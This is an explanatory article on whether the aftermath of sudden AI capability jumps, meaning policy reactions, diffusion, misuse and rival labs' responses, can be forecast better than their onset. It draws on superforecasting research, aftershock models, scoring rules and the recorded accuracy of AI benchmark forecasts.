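# Forecasting the aftermath of sudden AI capability jumps

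## What a capability jump is, and what it means to forecast its aftermath

A capability jump occurs when a new AI model can do something its predecessors did badly or not at all, well before the earlier pace of progress would have produced it. The date of the jump is its onset. Forecasters have no reliable method for predicting onsets, but some argue that they can do better with the aftermath, meaning what follows the jump within a stated period: how governments react, how the new capability spreads, who misuses it, and what competing AI companies do. If they are right, a government could prepare usefully for a jump without knowing when it will happen.

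The argument started outside AI, in *Superforecasting* (2015), where the psychologist Philip Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner applied it to terrorism. They were answering Nassim Taleb, a statistician and investor who uses the term "black swan" for a rare, high-impact event that nobody foresaw. Taleb holds that such events drive history, which would leave forecasters able to predict only minor events. Tetlock and Gardner conceded that forecasters might not foresee an event like the attacks of 11 September 2001. But the attacks raised more ordinary questions, such as whether the United States would threaten war if the Taliban, who ruled Afghanistan, refused to hand over Osama bin Laden, and whether the Taliban would comply. People with good track records do well on questions like these. The consequences are also a large part of why people call 9/11 a black swan. As Shortform's *A Black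 Swan Event* summarizes the argument, unpredictable things happen constantly, and 9/11 became a turning point because a decade of armed conflict and an overhaul of air travel security followed.

The evidence for this is good but narrower than the argument. It comes from forecasting tournaments that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, began a decade after the attacks. Thousands of volunteers put probabilities on world events, and the most accurate became known as superforecasters. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) report in *False Dichotomy Alert* that on more than 400 questions over four years, the error scores of Tetlock's team were 25% to 70% lower than those of its comparison groups, including a prediction market of intelligence analysts with access to classified information. The organisers had picked questions that would resolve soon and whose outcomes experts had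 rated 10% to 90% likely. Tetlock and colleagues say nobody has tested whether the same methods work on rare, high-impact events.

Forecasts also become less accurate as they look further ahead. Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, estimated that superforecasters looking 400 days ahead were about as accurate as regular forecasters looking 80 days ahead, and said that at five years it is very hard for anyone to do appreciably better than chance. Whether the Taliban would comply was a question about the next few weeks. The hundreds of thousands of casualties in the wars that followed were surely a weightier consequence of 9/11, but nothing in the tournament record suggests that anyone could have forecast those casualties in September 2001.

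The boundary between an event and its aftermath is also somewhat flexible. A reader's notes on the book, in Biopolitics and Bionews (2016), include its example of the French Revolution. The storming of the Bastille took one day, but if the event includes the ten years of upheaval that followed, it no longer looks so unpredictable. Either definition is reasonable in a history, but a test has to fix the onset and length of the aftermath beforehand. If forecasters may decide afterwards what belongs to the event, the claim can hardly fail. The word "unpredictable" needs the same care. Shortform points out that in 1998 the Federal Aviation Administration analysed a scenario in which hijackers flew cargo planes into the World Trade Center, so people had imagined this kind of attack even though they did not know the day.

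### Measuring a jump

"Well before the earlier pace would have produced it" needs a number. The research group AI Impacts supplies one in AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a study of sudden advances in the history of technology. Take the best result so far on some measure and the rate at which results had been improving. Work out how many years of progress, at that old rate, the new result represents, then subtract the years that really passed:

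$$\text{jump in years} = \frac{\text{new result} - \text{old result}}{\text{earlier gain per year}} - \text{years elapsed}$$

In an example from AI Impacts, the last result was 600 units, five years ago, and progress had been running at 2 units a year. A new development then reaches 800 units. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the jump equals 95 years of progress at that rate. AI Impacts calls a jump moderate if it is 10 to 100 years and large if it is 100 years or more. It calls a jump robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new result plainly falls outside it.

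The researchers examined 38 trends, including building height and the temperature at which materials superconduct. They found 88 jumps of at least ten years' worth of progress, from 63 separate events. Only ten events produced jumps that were both large and robust. One was the first nuclear weapons, which represented about 7,000 years' worth of progress in energy released per weight of explosive. Twelve of the 38 trends contained at least one large, robust jump. The share for technology in general is probably lower, because the researchers looked for trends likely to contain such jumps.

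Neither of the two AI trends in the collection, the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018 and progress in image recognition, shows a jump of even ten years. The image recognition trend includes AlexNet, the 2012 program famous as a breakthrough, but the researchers had only two years of earlier competition results to compare it with, so the finding reflects that short record as much as the program itself. Measuring jumps in years of progress at the old rate suits AI better than the ten-year threshold does. Ten years is sensible for ships and bridges, but an AI test may last only a few years before models master it, so an advance worth two or three years could already upset everyone's plans.

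The measured size of a jump depends on the trend and the metric that a forecaster chooses in advance. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of its time if ship sizes had been growing linearly or exponentially, but only 11 or 13 years ahead if a steeper, hyperbolic curve is fitted to the same records. Nuclear weapons were an enormous jump in power per weight but no clear jump in power per dollar.

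Even with an agreed measure, a jump can have more than one date. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the first transatlantic telegraph cable, which opened in 1858. Until then, a message from New York to London took more than a week by ship. The cable carried 98 words in 16 hours, and people celebrated in the streets. But it was so slow that a ship would have been quicker for anything over about 1,400 words, and it failed after about a month. A lasting cable came in 1866. The measured score and public awareness jumped in 1858, but most of the gain in usefulness came in 1866. Anyone who dated the jump to 1858 and predicted that trade would be transformed over the next year would have been badly wrong, despite being right about the technology.

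A useful ability can jump even when the technology behind it improves gradually. Aircraft speed and range increased bit by bit from 1903, but at first no aircraft could cross the Atlantic. When their range reached the width of the ocean in 1919, the speed of the fastest crossing roughly quadrupled at once.

An AI company may likewise measure a new ability in its own tests months before customers can use it, and the public may notice only when the ability appears in a popular product or a scandal. The different parts of the aftermath probably start at different times, because rival companies can react to a rumour about a test score, while criminals need access to the ability and politicians mostly respond to what voters and journalists have noticed.

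### From capability to consequences

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) separate three stages: technical capability, operational deployment and the transformation of society. They attribute part of the disagreement among AI forecasters to people naming dates for different stages. These dates can be decades apart. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that they cite, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to put the machines to work. A capability's diffusion lag is the time between its first appearance and its wide availability or use, and forecasting an aftermath often means forecasting a lag of this kind.

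A forecast is worth scoring only if its question leaves no room for argument later. A real example is *Before 2 October 2021, will the Taliban submit credentials to the Secretary-General* (2021), which the public forecasting site Good Judgment Open posted on 27 August 2021, the month the Afghan government collapsed. It names an actor, a formal act and a deadline, so the answer is a matter of record. It is a decent template for questions about AI. Suppose a company announces a model that makes a jump on a public test of finding software flaws. The questions below, invented for illustration, cover the four kinds of aftermath.

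| Kind of aftermath | Example question | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Policy reaction | Within 180 days of the announcement, will the US government publish a binding rule that restricts the release of models with this ability? | The *Federal Register*, the government's official journal |
| Diffusion | Within 12 months, will an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run) match the score? | The test's public results table |
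| Misuse | Within 12 months, will US prosecutors unseal an indictment stating that the accused used such a model to break into a computer system? | Court records |
| Response by other labs | Within 90 days, will a competing company sell access to a model that matches the score? | The competitor's product page and the results table |

The misuse question shows the drawback of this precision. It resolves based on indictments, and a successful intruder may never be indicted, so a "no" could mean that nobody misused the model or that nobody got caught. Tetlock describes the general problem that tournament questions have to be small to be resolvable, while people care about large questions. He recommends asking clusters of small questions that bear on the same large one. For misuse, that might mean adding questions about insurance claims, emergency software patches and the companies' own reports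 of abuse.

### Conditional forecasts and how to score them

A forecaster can take on an aftermath after the jump has happened, as with the questions about the Taliban, or before it. Before the jump the right tool is a conditional forecast: a probability for one event on the assumption that another event happens. Say a forecaster sees a 20% chance of a jump next year, and a 12% chance that there will be both a jump and a new binding rule within six months of it. Her conditional forecast of the rule, given the jump, is

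$$P(\text{rule} \mid \text{jump}) = \frac{P(\text{rule and jump})}{P(\text{jump})} = \frac{0.12}{0.20} = 0.60$$

If she halves her estimate for the jump from 20% to 10%, and the joint probability falls with it from 12% to 6%, her forecast for the aftermath given a jump is still 60%. The claim is coherent because she can have a definite view of the aftermath while being very unsure about the onset. The drawback is that her forecast can't be scored if no jump comes, and by her original estimate there is an 80% chance of that.

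A causal forecast estimates the difference an event would make, which a conditional forecast does not. Suppose she gives the rule only a 15% chance if there is no jump. The jump would not necessarily be the cause of the 45-point gap. Growing rivalry between the United States and China might both speed up AI research and make officials more willing to restrict it. Officials usually want the causal estimate. Sarma and colleagues complain that knowing an event has a 20% chance does little to help a decision-maker judge whether a given course of action would change that chance, and they recommend building forecasts around conditional questions for that reason.

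Most good forecasts start from a base rate, which is how often an outcome occurred in a set of similar past cases. If governments had issued binding rules within six months of 5 out of 20 earlier jumps (the numbers are invented), the base rate would be 25%. The hard part is choosing which cases to count. In AI Impacts' collection, large, robust jumps made up 1.4% of new results, but 4.9% in trends that contained at least one such jump. Someone asking how often jumps happen could defend either number.

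The standard measure of error is the Brier score: the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, averaged over all questions. Lower is better. Take four new jumps, only one of which leads to a rule. A forecaster gave that one 60% and each of the others 20%. Her Brier score is

$$\frac{(0.6-1)^2 + 3 \times (0.2-0)^2}{4} = \frac{0.16 + 0.12}{4} = 0.07$$

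How good a score of 0.07 is depends on how hard the questions were. The skill score accounts for this by measuring the percentage by which a forecaster's error is smaller than that of a simple reference forecast. Repeating the 25% base rate four times would have scored 0.1875, so her skill score is 1 − 0.07 ÷ 0.1875, or about 63%.

The choice of reference can considerably change how skilled a forecaster appears. *Superforecasting* uses a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2, on which random guessing gets 0.5, according to the extracts in Principus' *Philip Tetlock, Dan Gardner* (2022). AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that random guessing on one set of tournament questions would have scored 0.53, and that the best superforecaster of the second year, Doug Lorch, scored 0.14. His score was 74% better than guessing and, according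 to the same source, a little over 60% better than that of the tournament's control group, a tougher standard. Sometimes a simple reference leaves little room for improvement. In an example from *Superforecasting* quoted by Slate Star Codex (2016), analysts won great praise for calling all 50 states correctly in the 2012 US presidential election, but predicting that every state would vote as it had in 2008 would have got 48 right.

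Suppose a jump occurs in one month out of fifty, and a forecaster says "2%" every month. His Brier score is about 0.02, far better than the 0.07 of the woman who forecast rules. But his skill score is zero because he only repeated the base rate, and he gave no warning in the month of the jump. Comparing onset and aftermath forecasts by raw Brier score would therefore make dates look easier to forecast than consequences, when by skill score they are harder.

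Forecasters can also be confident and agree with one another without being accurate. If ten experts all give an event a 90% chance and it does not happen, each has a Brier score of 0.81 on that question. Accuracy can be measured only once outcomes are known, and Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the main weaknesses of AI forecasting.

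## Why the aftermath might be easier or harder to forecast than the date

Anyone forecasting the date of the next capability jump has to do it without knowing what the jump will be. Once it has happened, forecasters of the aftermath do know, and this alone can remove much of their error. Suppose the next jump is equally likely to be in biology or in mathematics, and that a government would issue a binding rule after 90% of biology jumps but only 20% of mathematics jumps (the numbers are invented). A forecaster who states the true probability $p$ of an event can expect a Brier score of

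$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p)$$

Before the jump, a forecaster's best estimate of the chance of a government rule is 55%, for an expected Brier score of about 0.25. Afterwards, her estimate is either 90% or 20%, and her expected score halves to 0.125 (lower is better), though she understands governments no better than before.

The aftermath is also near in time. Even superforecasters lose accuracy as they look further ahead, because more things can intervene. Tetlock repeats the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's comparison with card shuffling, in which about seven shuffles destroy all information about a deck's original order. On five-year questions in earlier tournaments, even the people who beat chance did no better than simple extrapolation.

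However, this horizon is short only when measured from the jump. Someone who forecasts today how Congress will behave in the six months after a jump in 2031 is looking five years ahead, at a Congress that voters have not yet elected.

Institutions also tend to respond in similar ways each time, so forecasters can draw base rates from past cases. Agencies have to consult before they regulate, legislatures keep to a calendar, and companies usually answer a rival's product with one of their own. In policy, the usual response may be inaction. Sarma and colleagues note that AI systems have passed professional exams, mastered tests designed to stay hard for years and reached consumers very quickly, and that no single milestone changed policy dramatically. A forecaster who predicted "no dramatic change" every time would have had an excellent record, but those forecasts would have been little help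 to a government that wanted to know which jump would be the exception.

### The earthquake comparison

Seismologists forecast aftershocks even though they cannot predict major earthquakes, and some AI forecasters hope to do the same for sudden capability jumps. According to the US Geological Survey's *PubTalk 1/2018* (2018), no scientist has ever predicted a major earthquake, and the agency does not expect to learn how in the foreseeable future. But it issues a first aftershock forecast about 20 minutes after an earthquake of magnitude 5 or more in the United States, covering periods from the next day to the next year, according to *Evaluating the Forecasting Performance of U.S. Geological Survey Aftershock Forecasts* (Hardebeck and Schneider, 2025).

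The basis is the Omori law, which the Japanese seismologist Fusakichi Omori described in 1894: the rate of aftershocks falls roughly in inverse proportion to the time since the main shock. The version that USGS uses also takes account of size:

$$R = 10^{\,a + b(M_{\text{main}} - M)}\,(T + c)^{-p}$$

Here $R$ is the number of aftershocks per day of magnitude $M$ or more, $T$ days after a main shock of magnitude $M_{\text{main}}$. The parameter $a$ reflects how many aftershocks the region tends to produce, $b$ how strongly the rate depends on the size of the main shock, and $p$ how fast the rate falls, while $c$ is a short delay before the decline begins. For a magnitude 7 main shock, with illustrative values of $a = -2$, $b = 1$, $c = 0.05$ and $p = 1$, adding up the rates gives about five expected aftershocks of magnitude 5 or more in the first week and 0.7 in the second. The second figure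 means a roughly 50% chance of at least one that week, which emergency services can use in their planning.

The law describes an average, and individual sequences differ widely from it. Raising $a$ by 0.5 roughly triples every expected count, so USGS starts with a range of values from similar regions and revises it as aftershocks occur. The largest aftershock is on average 1.2 magnitudes smaller than the main shock, but USGS says the gap can range from 0.1 to 3 or more. *Design and Implementation of a ~25-Yr Pseudoprospective Earthquake Forecasting Experiment in China* (2025) ran 100,000 simulations for each forecast window. In tests like this, the actual number of earthquakes can exceed the number in every simulation.

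Seismologists can also mistake a foreshock for the main shock. USGS gives the example of Japan in 2011, where a magnitude 7.3 earthquake counted as the main shock until a magnitude 9.1 earthquake struck two days later. A second, larger AI jump could likewise arrive while forecasters are still working out the consequences of the first.

USGS's *The Past Holds the Key to the Future of Aftershock Forecasting* (2018) describes how two of the agency's seismologists, Nicholas van der Elst and Morgan Page, tried forecasting aftershocks without a formula. They looked up past sequences that had begun like the new one and used the outcomes of those sequences as the range of possibilities, which is a very simple form of base-rate forecasting. This method usually did about as well as a standard statistical model, and far fewer sequences exceeded its upper limit than the model's.

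Knowing the mechanism has helped aftershock forecasters less than one might expect. *Aftershock forecasting* (Hardebeck, Llenos and colleagues, 2024) reports that forecasts based on the physics of stress in rock sometimes match the statistical models but do not outperform them. A neural network trained on sequences from around the world did beat the agency's operational forecast, according to *Earthquake Aftershock Forecasting using Conditional Generative Models* (Zhu, 2026). All of the successful methods draw on a large catalogue of past sequences, whereas forecasters of AI jumps have only a handful of past cases and still disagree about which ones count.

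### Whether social reactions follow a law

Some social reactions follow something like the Omori law. *Power law relaxation in a complex system*, by Lillo and Mantegna, reports that large price swings after a stock market crash become rarer in the same way as earthquake aftershocks. Petersen, Wang and colleagues (2010), in *Market dynamics immediately before and after financial shocks*, found similar patterns around 219 mostly smaller shocks on American markets in 2001 and 2002. They followed 531 stocks minute by minute for 90 minutes before and after each shock, and found that the size of a shock was related to the number of swings after it. The constants vary, though. For the main Shanghai index, *Relaxation dynamics of aftershocks after large volatility shocks in the SSEC index* (2007) reports a clearly steeper decline than Omori's.

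The kind of shock matters as well. Crane and Sornette (2008), in *Robust dynamic classes revealed by measuring the response function*, tracked daily views of nearly five million YouTube videos. About 90% of the videos had little activity or fluctuated at random. In the rest, a burst of views died away in proportion to $1/t^p$, where $t$ is the time since the peak, but $p$ clustered around three different values:

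| What caused the burst | Typical $p$ | Views on day 10, as a share of day 1 |
|---|---|---|
| An outside event, with little sharing afterwards | 1.4 | 4% |
| An outside event, with a lot of sharing afterwards | 0.6 | 25% |
| Word of mouth | 0.2 | 63% |

Someone who knew a burst had happened but not which kind could be wrong about the tenth day by a factor of nearly 16.

All these regularities concern counts of many small acts, in which one person's quirks hardly matter. Downloads of an open-weight model, or attempts to commit fraud with it, might well behave similarly. An emergency order, however, is one decision by a few people. It is more like a single aftershock than a sequence, and *What Are Aftershocks, Foreshocks and Earthquake Clusters?* describes individual aftershocks as random and unpredictable. If similar laws exist for the aftermath of AI jumps, they probably cover diffusion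 and some misuse but leave out most of what governments and rival labs do.

### Where forecasts of the aftermath go wrong

The term "jump" covers events that have little in common. A model that finds software flaws worries different groups of people from one that proves theorems, and those groups have different powers to respond. Ten past jumps may therefore include only one or two good precedents for the next.

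Many of the consequences that people fear most also depend on several steps. For a new hacking ability to cause a blackout, criminals have to get hold of the model, use it against a power company, get past the company's defences and reach the machines that control the grid. If each step has an 80% chance given the steps before it, the chance of the blackout is $0.8^4$, or 41%. Errors at each step multiply too. If the true figure for each step is 70%, the chance is only 24%, so a forecaster who was ten points too high at each step would give the blackout 1.7 times its true probability.

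Detailed stories make the aftermath harder to forecast. When Tetlock's subjects thought through specific ways the Cuban missile crisis could have turned violent, they judged too many of them likely, and their probabilities for the possible endings added up to far more than one. Forecasts of the first step or two are probably the most reliable.

People's politics affect what they think will follow from an event more than what they think of the event itself. In the early 1990s, Tetlock asked experts whether the Soviet Union would still exist if Ronald Reagan had never been president. Conservatives thought it probably would, and liberals thought it probably would not. The answers tracked ideology so closely that the question could have been used to measure it. Yet both sides accepted that Reagan could easily have died in the 1981 assassination attempt, and disagreed only about what would have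 happened without him.

People with different politics might similarly agree that an AI jump is coming but disagree about whether it will bring mass unemployment or a boom. Surveys of economists can measure this disagreement. The comparison with Reagan is imperfect, because nobody can check what would have happened without him, whereas forecasts about the months after a real jump can be checked. Ideology can influence forecasts most when they can never be checked, as with causal forecasts or conditional forecasts about jumps that never happen.

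Following events from the start can also make people slower to understand them. Tetlock describes an experiment in which people watch a blurred picture of a dog gradually sharpen. Those who start with the blurriest version recognise the dog later than those who join halfway, because they have already committed to a wrong guess. John McLaughlin, a former deputy director of the CIA, similarly noticed that newcomers among the agency's analysts were the quickest to realise that East Germany was disintegrating. People seem likely to make this mistake in the first days after an AI jump, when they have a company's own claims and a few striking examples to go on.

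Unlike aftershock forecasts, forecasts about AI can also influence what they predict, because officials and companies read them. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The American semiconductor industry used it as a baseline for its plans, and Gordon Moore himself called it more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy, because companies knew that they would fall behind if they did not keep to that pace.

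Forecasts can also prevent the events they predict. If a respected forecaster gives a 70% chance of a ban within six months of a jump, the lab may delay its release or promise new safeguards, and the ban may never come. The forecaster then gets a poor score for a reasonable and useful forecast. Forecasts of capability dates can affect outcomes too, as Moore's law did, but forecasts of the aftermath are probably more likely to do so. The aftermath consists largely of decisions that people can change within a week of reading the forecast, whereas a lab cannot produce a breakthrough at will.

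Air accident investigation may be a better model than seismology for some of these questions. Investigators could explain in great detail how frozen air pressure probes, severe storms and an uncorrected stall led Air France flight 447 to crash into the Atlantic, but Tetlock points out that they could not have predicted the crash. The political scientist Robert Axelrod replied that they do make the useful prediction that airlines will have fewer crashes if they keep replacing faulty probes. Similarly, a forecaster might predict that tighter access to a model will reduce the number of attacks without being able to say who will attack whom.

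### Why raw scores cannot settle the question

These arguments point in different directions, so the matter needs data. Raw Brier scores flatter forecasts of dates, as with the man who said "2%" every month, and the problem remains even for a forecaster with a perfect model. Imagine that jumps have a constant hazard, meaning that the chance of one in the next month is always the same, however long people have already waited. If the mean wait is five years, the chance of a jump within $t$ years is

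$$P(\text{jump within } t) = 1 - e^{-t/5}$$

Even a forecaster who knows that this formula is exactly right, and so has the best possible model, can say almost nothing useful about when the jump will come. Her 90% interval for the date runs from about three months to 15 years.

If the question is "Will it come within a year?", though, she answers 0.18 and can expect a Brier score of 0.148. For a reaction that followed 8 of 10 past jumps, Laplace's rule gives a probability of (8 + 1) ÷ (10 + 2), or 0.75. The rule adds one imaginary case of each outcome so that small samples do not produce overconfident forecasts. If 0.75 is the true probability, the expected score is 0.188, which is higher, and therefore worse, than the score for the question about the date, even though nobody knows the date.

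Whether the aftermath is easier to forecast than the date depends heavily on the window the question-writer picks. In the first three rows of the table below, the forecaster knows equally little about the date, and only the window changes. In the last row, the forecaster can tell apart two equally common kinds of jump, one with a 95% chance of the reaction and the other with a 55% chance, for an average of 75%.

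| Question | Forecast | Expected Brier score | Skill score against the base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump within a month? | 0.017 | 0.016 | 0 |
| Jump within a year? | 0.18 | 0.148 | 0 |
| Jump within three and a half years? | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0 |
| Reaction, with the same forecast for every jump | 0.75 | 0.188 | 0 |
| Reaction, with separate forecasts for the two kinds of jump | 0.95 or 0.55 | 0.148 | 21% |

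The forecaster in the last row has the same raw score, to three decimal places, as someone forecasting a jump within a year, but only she improved on the base rate.

A fair test would therefore compare skill scores. The same people would forecast both the date and the aftermath, over equal periods and with similar base rates, and the organisers would fix the questions and reference forecasts before anyone knew the answers. The test would also have to allow for the possibility that onsets are less random than a constant hazard, since a lab's employees may see a jump coming. The reference forecast for reactions would be hard to set because there are so few past cases. If every true rate was equally plausible beforehand, then after 8 reactions in 10 cases there is a 90% chance that the true rate lies between 53% and 92%. A forecaster could therefore look skilled merely because the reference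 was poor.

### Why decisions still need the date

Even a perfect forecast of the aftermath would not tell a government how much to spend on preparing for it. Preparation pays only if

$$P(\text{jump while the preparation lasts}) \times \text{benefit} > \text{cost}$$

Suppose a response team costs $10 million and would prevent $40 million of damage if a jump came while the team was in place. The team is worth funding only if the chance of a jump in that period exceeds 25%. With the constant hazard above, the chance is only 18% over one year, so a team that lasts one year would cost more than its expected benefit. If the same money kept the team going for three years, the chance would be 45% and the expected benefit $18 million. The $40 million comes from forecasting the aftermath, but the decision also requires an estimate of the hazard.

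Sarma and colleagues favour investments such as technical expertise and the capacity to test AI systems, partly because lasting preparations make the exact date matter less. They also warn against arguing that being unprepared would do so much harm that any precaution is worthwhile. Money spent on speculative scenarios cannot be spent on present problems, and nobody can count the innovations that premature rules prevent.

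In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, the economist Jason Abaluck (2026) proposes building forecasts directly into regulation. An outside agency would run AI forecasting models with read-only access to the code, training runs and research notes of every leading lab. The models would estimate the probability of specified disasters over periods from one month to a year if a lab went ahead with its plans. A high enough probability would trigger regulatory action, most naturally a pause in development. The pause would end when the forecast risk of resuming had stayed lower for a fixed period.

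One of Abaluck's sample questions assumes that OpenAI deploys a future model, GPT-7, before June 2028 without enhanced biosecurity safeguards. It asks for the probability that, by June 2029, at least a million people die in an incident to which access to the model substantially contributed. Regulators could permit or forbid the deployment, so they would not need to guess its date, but they would still need to know how soon the danger might follow. Abaluck says a more than 10% risk of extinction within a year would call for immediate action, but leaves the general choice of thresholds to separate analysis.

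The scheme would face several of the difficulties above. Labs might respond by becoming more careful, as Abaluck wants, or by hiding information, for which he proposes penalties up to criminal liability. A pause that worked would also leave the forecast unresolved, because the deployment it assumed would not have happened. Abaluck accepts that a conditional forecast can show that some action is necessary without showing which one.

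He would check the models' accuracy on events that happen often, such as release dates and security incidents short of disaster. The weakness of this test is that accuracy on those events may not carry over to forecasts of a million deaths.

### The dispute over rare disasters

Taleb and Tetlock have been arguing about that step for over a decade. In their joint paper, *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure* (2013), they distinguished yes/no predictions from real exposures, where the size of the gain or loss varies, and held that rare extreme events matter far more for exposures. They later fell out over what followed from this. In *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (2020), Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo used COVID-19 to argue against single-number forecasts of quantities whose extreme values are unusually common and large. In the published version, they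 called the superforecasting programme a masquerade.

Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, put the objection mathematically. Let $P_K$ be the probability that an event does more harm than some threshold $K$, and let $G_K$ be the expected harm from events above the threshold. Then

$$G_K = K P_K + \int_K^\infty P_x \, dx$$

A tournament measures skill at estimating $P_K$. The integral covers how far the toll might exceed the threshold, and it can be much larger than $K P_K$. Suppose there is a 1% chance of an incident that kills more than 1,000 people, so that $K P_K$ is 10 deaths. If the chance of exceeding a given toll falls with the cube of the toll, the expected number of deaths is 15. If it falls with the power 1.1, the expected number is 110. Two forecasters who agree on the 1% could therefore differ sevenfold in the number of deaths they expect. Taleb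 and colleagues put the power for pandemics and wars below 1, which makes the expected value infinite if the toll has no upper limit. The world's population sets a limit, but the worst cases would still account for most of the expected deaths.

Tetlock and colleagues had by then conceded part of the point, writing that there are sound statistical reasons to expect the benefit of their methods to fall toward zero as events become rarer. But they argued that Taleb needs probabilities too. Nobody can guard against every threat, and without some judgment of likelihood, anyone with a frightening enough story could veto any technology, from genetically modified crops to the Large Hadron Collider. Better forecasters also let policymakers be cautious with fewer false alarms. In one illustration, superforecasters who wanted to catch half of the real threats would raise false alarms in 16% of harmless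 cases, against 31% for regular forecasters. Tetlock and colleagues see the two approaches as complementary, with forecasters estimating the odds and policymakers deciding how many false alarms to tolerate.

Taleb and colleagues deny this and say that the 2013 paper meant the opposite. They ask for proof that moving the estimated probability of conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17% would make any practical difference. This seems too dismissive, since under a threshold rule like Abaluck's, that change would alter the decision whenever the threshold fell between the two estimates.

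Their main objection matters little when the question is whether a rival lab will match a test score within 90 days, because a yes or no gives most of the information people want. It matters much more for misuse, since an incident that killed a million people and one that killed a hundred million would both count as "yes" on Abaluck's sample question. Asking about several death tolls would recover some of the missing information, but the IARPA tournaments did not test forecasters on events this unlikely.

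## How well forecasters have predicted when AI capabilities arrive

People have been forecasting scores on AI benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, since at least 2021. Sarma and colleagues describe a contest, run by the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt from 2021 to 2023, in which AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress. On MATH, a set of competition math problems, the actual score was so high that they had thought it very unlikely. Superforecasters at the firm Hypermind were the furthest off, while Steinhardt and the crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, were the most accurate.

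In a larger test, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 superforecasters and specialists answered questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics from June to October 2022, and tried to change one another's minds. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the scores. The table shows the probabilities each group assigned in 2022 to the outcomes that occurred.

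| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in dozens of subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Better language models were behind all four results, so the forecasters probably made something closer to one large mistake than four separate ones. It was still a bad miss, because even with a common cause, the chance of all four can't be higher than the chance of the least likely one, which superforecasters put at 2.3% and experts at 8.6%. If the results had been independent, the chance of all four would have been about 1 in 32,000 based on the superforecasters' forecasts and about 1 in 500 based on the experts'.

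The forecasters underestimated AI progress but overestimated progress in two climate technologies, so general wariness of new technology doesn't explain their AI errors. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air that year as the machines actually did. Adjusting every forecast to assume that technology arrives earlier would have improved the AI forecasts and made the climate ones worse.

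Over all 38 questions, the Forecasting Research Institute found the two groups about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups did no better than the simple rules of assuming no change or extending the current trend. These rules did well partly because many of the questions concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still did not beat the extended trend. Extending the trend is therefore hard to beat on most questions about technology, but it cannot predict the onset of a capability jump, because a jump is by definition a larger change than the trend would have produced.

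### Expert forecasts since 2025

In June 2025 the institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly surveys a large group. The respondents in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) were 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys.

AI has already exceeded several of their forecasts. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. That was about five years earlier than the median forecast, but AI's abilities had improved less than the top score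 had. The set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five, and the four leading models before it had solved three between them.

AI came close to another of the panel's year-end forecasts within three weeks. The research group METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, based on how long they take a human expert. When Wave 8 of the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

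In the same wave, the organisers repeated a question from nine months earlier about how important AI will be by 2040. The statistician Nate Silver devised the scale, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among people who answered both times, the mean rose modestly, from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. About three-quarters of participants moved by no more than one level.

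The panel also gave dates for artificial general intelligence, which the organisers defined as an affordable commercial system that outperforms 90% of professionals at nearly all of their non-physical work. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that it exists and, if they do, expected that to happen in 2050. The superforecasters' median was 2047. Only the question about AI's importance repeated an earlier one, so we can't measure how far the panel's dates have moved. Superforecasters also expected faster progress on time horizons, with 80% success on eight-hour tasks by 2028, against 2030 for experts, although they had been the more sceptical group in the 2022 tournament.

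Forecasters' largest known miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 published AI researchers answered a survey about when AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that their median answer was about 2054. In September 2026 AI seems to have solved a Millennium problem, though formal validation could take several years, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd, who sits on the LEAP panel and had argued that AI would advance quickly, had given a 7% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem by the end of 2027. Forecasters also expected AI to match expert virologists at troubleshooting laboratory work years later than it did.

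### Specialists who changed their dates

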